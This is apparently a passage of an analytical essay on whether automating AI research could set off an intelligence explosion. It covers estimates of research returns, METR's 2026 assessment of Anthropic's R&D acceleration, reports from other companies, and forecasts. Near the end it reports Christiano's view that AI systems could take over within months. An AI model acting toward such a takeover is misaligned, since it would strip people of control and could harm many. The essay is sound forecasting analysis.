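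Thorstad also argues that Bostrom misreads history. Bostrom's worked example assumes that roughly constant effort had been doubling AI's capability every 18 months. Thorstad objects that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence did not improve as fast as hardware.

The objection about effort is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of capability, not for one more doubling. By 2014, chips were gaining about three million times as many transistors a year as in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen about 165,000-fold. If capability is measured by transistor count, Bostrom's equation still leads to a point at which capability becomes infinite.

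The case against Bostrom's example therefore depends on the other objection. If intelligence rose at a constant rate while effort rose 18-fold, each unit of intelligence became 18 times as hard to gain, and the example fails. We would need a scale of intelligence to decide between Bostrom and this objection, and neither provides one.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimating r for software avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, usually as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. Then r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, or equivalently the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency.

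Eth and Davidson collected efficiency figures from several fields. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, while for the computer game Dota it halved every 25 days. For language models, they chose a halving time of six months, which lies between estimates of about eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running a model. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort.

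Tadepalli measures effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. r is above 1 only if efficiency doubles faster than that.

| Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | r, with effort doubling every 9.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, as rounded by Eth and Davidson | 6 months | 1.6 |
| Computing power to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 7.1 months | 1.4 |
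| Computing power for pretraining to a fixed standard | 8.4 months | 1.2 |
| Pretraining, counting only gains that don't depend on a model's size | 7.7 years | 0.1 |

Tadepalli pools the last three measures with one from computer vision and gets an r of 1.07. The very low figure comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Most of the gain it found from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that help larger models more. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, those gains might slow too.

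Counting only staff also favors proponents, because computing power for research has grown too. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, and progress depended on it instead of on staff, r would be about 0.6. However, Forethought notes that efficiency figures leave out new abilities, such as those that turned a text predictor into a useful assistant. Counting these would raise r, and they may have contributed more to progress than efficiency did.

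Tadepalli compares his result with four earlier studies, by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Study | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
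| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. The evidence leans towards acceleration but is far from establishing it.

### How fast an explosion these numbers imply

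Eth and Davidson expect full automation to bring a jump in research speed before any acceleration starts, because a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts the current frontier AI workforce in the thousands and the number of automated researchers that could join it in the millions. Whatever the value of r, multiplying the workforce by a thousand makes research about 63 times as fast if duplication is moderate (λ = 0.6 in the standard model) and about eight times as fast if it is severe (λ = 0.3).

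Progress after the jump does depend on r. The table shows what happens at Davidson and Houlden's central figure for r and at both ends of their range, if the first doubling of efficiency after the jump takes three months, λ is 0.6, and no ceiling or minimum training time limits progress.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to grow 8-fold | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
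| 0.4 | 187% | 19 months | 148 years |
| 1 | 100% | 9 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 93% | 8.4 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 | 74% | 6.9 months | 11 months |

The outcomes range from a process that fizzles out after a few doublings to a thousandfold gain within a year, which is consistent with Forethought's conclusion that an explosion could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months. Whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference by itself. With an r of 0.9, the thousandfold gain would take 37 months, so showing that r is slightly below 1 would rule out infinite growth in finite time but not a few years of very fast progress.

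Predicted dates become almost useless near the threshold, because the infinite point moves further into the future as λ gets closer to β. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the infinite point comes after about 17 months when the difference between λ and β is 0.39, the value Li and colleagues use for illustration, and after 54 years when it is 0.01. They prove that if the difference could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait is infinite, even assuming an explosion is certain.

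### Efficiency and capability

An explosion occurs in Tadepalli's model only if the returns (r) to both efficiency and capability are above 1. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he infers the share AI can do from time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He then estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from software, he gets a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

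When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

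The capability figure seems the shakier of the two. Tadepalli estimates that when the horizon grows from 2 hours to 16, people are left with only about 7% of the work they had before. That would be surprising if much of a researcher's work lies between the tasks, as Narayanan believes. If the estimate is wrong, capability could be the limiting factor after all. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, and it counts superhuman judgement about what to research only as greater efficiency, so it could miss an explosion as well as wrongly predict one.

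### Naam's weak loop

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop is one where each improvement leads to another of equal size, a 10% improvement today would lead to a further 1% to 2%, then to a fraction of a percent. The gains would total about 11% to 12.5%, and progress would then fall back to the pace that people and chips can maintain.

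Naam takes his model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who measure how strongly AI progress and AI research respond to each other. He relies partly on OpenAI's figures for its own research. According to Smith's summary, these show AI automating only short pieces of the process. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

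Calculating whether AI progress can sustain itself requires estimating how much AI capability increases with research effort and how much research speeds up as capability increases. Suppose that doubling research effort raises a model's score on a capability index from 150 to 165 and quadruples its time horizon, and that research then goes 10% faster. To sustain the loop, research would have to become twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% speedup is about one-seventh of a doubling, so the feedback is about seven times too weak.

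The choice of capability measure doesn't affect that answer as long as both responses use the same one. But an analyst who used the time horizon for the first response and the index for the second would find the loop twice as strong as it needs to be. Swapping the measures would make it look about a hundred times too weak. Naam's essay uses both index scores and time horizons, so the first thing to check in his figure is whether both responses use the same measure.

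Even a sound measurement of today's loop could be a poor guide to a fully automated one. While people do most of the research, doubling AI's efficiency adds little to the total labour. If AI supplied 15% of the labour and r were 1.2, the loop would have 18% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is within Naam's range. With the same r, it would sustain itself once AI supplied more than about 83% of the labour. Naam therefore needs a reason to think the loop would stay weak as AI replaces people. He offers diminishing returns, so the argument again depends on the value of r.

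The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near. As Smith reports, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This alone is weak evidence against an explosion, because ideas for improving chips also got harder to find while r was about 5.

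Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a more direct reason to expect a low r. It predicts more loss and repetition as companies apply more agents and computing power to a problem, which in the standard model means a low λ. It also endorses Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which means a high β.

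### Computing power, retraining and data

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a company went from a thousand researchers to a million without buying more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power as before. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well extra labour can substitute for computing power range from not at all to quite well. If it can't substitute at all, the larger workforce would add almost nothing to progress.

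Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Experiments would then take the place of researchers in the feedback loop. The reply fails if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the latest ones, because the number of such tests would stay fixed however efficient the software became. And if experiments drive progress, past growth in computing power suggests an r of about 0.6 at best, which is too low for acceleration. A shortage of chips could therefore stop the acceleration, though progress would continue. Tadepalli calls such a shortage one of the biggest potential obstacles and leaves it out of his model.

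Retraining is a milder problem because it slows the acceleration without stopping it. Each new model takes months to train, but Ord and Li et al. show that a fixed delay only prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, and that growth can still outpace every exponential.

More efficient training could shorten the rounds, as Forethought suggests, but the more a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten a round, the less it can use that gain to improve the model. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can repeat a three-month run in about three weeks, or train for three months again and get a much better model. It could also train for six or seven weeks with twice the effective computing power of the original run.

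A shortage of data probably won't stop AI from getting better at AI research, if Patel is right that automated researchers could take over filtering and generating text. But it may well stop the acceleration in fields with slow feedback, such as farming, where a crop trial takes a season no matter how many AI systems work on it.

### Several loops at once

Estimates of a software explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI could also design better chips and help make more of them. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* treats software as only the first of three feedback loops. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the chip production loop. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled employee might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would pay for many more such chips, and the AI systems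 running on them would help build the next ones.

Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance, far less than the five that chip research used to bring. The amount of work AI can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.2 times, more than the one doubling needed to double research effort again.

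Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study such combinations for the whole economy. According to Tadepalli, they treat AI as one sector in a network of technologies that help one another improve, and examine how much the speed of automation matters. An estimate of r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. The wider loops make an explosion more likely, but they don't make it sudden, because they depend on factories that take years to build.

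### A disagreement about a number

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. Thorstad's doubts are about the same returns. A sceptic who argues that r is 0.6 rather than 1.2 accepts that the higher estimate is coherent. The forecast of a software explosion can also be tested. It would be wrong if a company fully automated its software research, kept its chips fixed, and found that each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last.

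Naam's figure and Eth and Davidson's r could both be correct, because his describes today's loop and theirs describes full automation. Neither figure shows that superintelligence would follow, since efficiency could explode without any gain in intelligence. Thorstad's argument is about the growth of general intelligence, so he could accept an r of 1.2 and still reject the singularity hypothesis.

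## What AI companies' own research shows so far

Estimates of the returns to AI research come mostly from public records of past progress. AI companies have better evidence, including test results for unreleased models and records of how their researchers use AI, but outsiders seldom see it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine some of its evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

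Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

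METR's main conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores.

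| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |

The alternative analyses include estimates well below the 95% interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty. METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

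Even the highest figure is just short of three years of progress in one year, the lower of the two thresholds Davidson and Houlden used. Davidson expects a speed-up of about this size even from a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, so a doubling alone doesn't show that the loop is strong.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

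Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. These findings matter more to a takeoff forecast than the doubling does, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement.

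Another limit was that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, which would have covered how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of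 1.97x.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

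### How much AI must be helping the researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the extra progress has to come from software. If software normally accounts for half of all progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the total. If it normally accounts for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

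Software research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which makes the pace of software research proportional to the square root of labour. She allows for a two- to threefold software speed-up, which would require labour to have risen four- to ninefold. If the exponent for labour were 0.6 instead of 0.5, a three- to sixfold rise would be enough.

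Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold progress at its new pace. She roughly estimates that AI now in effect makes each researcher ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls hers very uncertain, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

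If she is right, a company's pace of progress could stay the same even while AI does a rapidly growing share of its research.

### What the companies report

The measures closest to everyday work show the largest changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That is about four times the speed-up METR found in benchmark scores. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and when code takes less effort to write, people are encouraged to build things that were never worth an engineer's time.

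OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both about 20% of the time.

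The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder work as the agents got better, but overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

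By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

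In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict if he meant that AI had raised the pace of progress, but not if he meant only that AI helps to build its successors, because that help might have only offset the growing difficulty of the research. Newer models might also have raised the pace since October. To settle this, Google DeepMind would have to publish its index for those models.

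### What one year of data can show

In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested in earlier technical reports that a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview, had produced a one-time jump. METR's figure of 1.9 could reflect such a jump, a lasting increase in the pace of progress, or a pace that is still rising. The table gives a simple version of each, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

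| What happened after October 2025 | Progress after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate jump of 0.9 years, then the old pace | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A constant pace of 1.9 times the old one | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| A pace that rises steadily, reaching 2.8 times the old one after a year | 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

All three give the same total after one year. Scores from within the year could help tell them apart, but after six months a constant pace and a rising one differ by less than three months of ordinary progress. They become much easier to distinguish in the second year.

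Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution is still rising. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. One version of the calculation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a figure of 1.2 for May. If both figures are right, AI's contribution grew quickly in six months. But the total pace of progress may have changed little. METR thinks other factors were probably more important at the start, and AI might have been replacing a temporary boost from them.

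An average can also accelerate when none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, even if neither company was growing faster than before. A capability index could behave the same way if it gave increasing weight to skills that had always improved quickly.

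### How much data it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues' ideal observer, who sees every improvement in AI software, needed nearly thirty improvements of 10% to tell accelerating growth from exponential growth. Their general formula shows what that number depends on. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies the software's level by 1 + h. Under exponential growth the average wait between improvements stays the same, while under accelerating growth it gets shorter. With a 5% risk of error, the number of improvements the observer must see is approximately

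n = 3.2 / [(p − 1) log(1 + h)]<sup>2/3</sup>

where p is the exponent that links the pace of progress to the level already reached, and log is the natural logarithm. Halving p − 1 raises the number by only about 59%, because the acceleration accumulates and each improvement makes the later ones come sooner.

| Size of each improvement | Exponent p | Improvements needed | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
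| 1% | 1.39 | 129 | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 1.39 | 29 | 15-fold |
| 1% | 1.1 | 320 | 24-fold |
| 10% | 1.1 | 71 | about 870-fold |

Acceleration is easier to detect if progress comes in many small steps, because random gaps between a few large steps can hide it. If acceleration is weak and the steps are large, most of a takeoff could be over before an observer was confident that growth was faster than exponential.

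Even when acceleration is strong, there could be little time left to respond. In Li and colleagues' illustrative example, the infinite point comes after about 17 months. With 10% improvements, an ideal observer would need an average of eleven months to detect the acceleration, leaving about six months for a response.

The uncertainty in a forecast of the date also shrinks only in proportion to the average time remaining. Li and colleagues prove this for an observer who knows all the model's parameters. With 10% steps and an exponent of 1.39, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 14% of its average. That is seven weeks when the average is a year, and one day when it is a week.

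Real observers know much less than the ideal observer, who is certain of the original pace. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Outsiders see papers and model releases rather than every effective idea. They may also see measures of activity, such as OpenAI's finding that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't an estimate of effective research labour, because an agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Even a perfect record couldn't establish that an infinite point lay ahead.

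### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, before most of these data existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

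The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", producing exponential growth. Past a certain point, the process would no longer need people. This definition doesn't require growth to become infinite or to happen within a set time, so someone who expected a thirty-year takeoff could accept it.

Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes on more research until it can work without people. They disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI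 to progress rapidly.

The study's numbers are a poor guide to how common each view is in the field, though it is better evidence of how researchers disagree and why. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed to take part. They found some of the people they invited by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through recommendations from earlier participants. People who think the subject is a waste of time were probably less likely to appear in those searches or to agree to an hour-long interview.

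### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Forecasters who seem to disagree about the date of an intelligence explosion are often forecasting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | An explosion has produced AI more competent than any human expert | before 2029 | about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | before 2029 | more than 50% |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | during 2027 | likely |
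| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | before 2028 | 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster |
| Christiano | AI systems take over | within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 | possible |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are closer than they may seem. Erdil gives an explosion a 20% probability, which is odds of one to four. That would rise to 50% with evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't.

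Christiano's forecast is about AI taking control rather than how intelligent it becomes. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as high, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). AI might take over before it surpasses people at everything, so Christiano's forecast and Erdil's sceptical one could both be right.

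The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment. Its previous model had failed badly, which surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even in the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November was less than 4%. The group says this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

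Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. A chart of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks points to late 2027. Among the runs of their full model that matched the speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

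The methods agree fairly well, but most depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent. If the 1.4 in METR's table is more accurate than 1.9, several of the dates should move back together.

The research-taste method reaches 2027 by extending the current pace in a straight line, without assuming further acceleration, so its forecast of automated research could be right even if METR detected only a lasting increase in speed. A sudden takeoff afterwards would require progress to keep accelerating. Tom Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues also use, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year likewise assumes that the acceleration compounds. Naam's estimate that the loop is several times too weak, published before METR's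 assessment, challenges that assumption.

### What would change people's minds

Narayanan expects people to keep the work between tasks, which he thinks is hard to specify as a task. Cotra asked him to imagine that full access to AI companies revealed people deferring to AI systems across broad areas of work, with the systems reaching the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money. He said that this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. It would show AI doing the work he expects people to keep.

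METR's public tests offer weaker evidence of the same kind. AI models failed to design useful evaluations for METR and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. The view that progress is confined to work a computer can check would be weakened if models began to design evaluations that METR wanted to use, and strengthened if they kept failing to do so while their time horizons grew.

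The AI Futures Project has already shown that a measurement can change its forecast by a year or more. New evidence could also move the predicted date later, as happened when Lifland and colleagues added the May speed-up of 1.2 to their model. The date moved because the added figure implied that AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most runs that matched the November figure. Cotra's reasoning suggests another test. If the help that researchers get from AI stops growing, progress should slow again, unless the company adds people or computing power faster than before.

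A second assessment of Anthropic in October 2027 could distinguish between patterns that look the same after one year, provided METR could correct for the benchmarks that newer models have nearly mastered. If the company's progress since October 2025 equaled about three years at the earlier pace, the jump was temporary. About four years' worth would indicate a lasting increase in speed, and well over five would indicate that progress was still accelerating.

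The AI Futures Project's forecast about automated researchers should also have come true or failed by the end of 2027. The group assumes that no company or government deliberately slows development by a substantial amount, so it would help to define a substantial slowdown now. Checking the forecast will require access to the companies, because the systems it describes may never go on sale. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.
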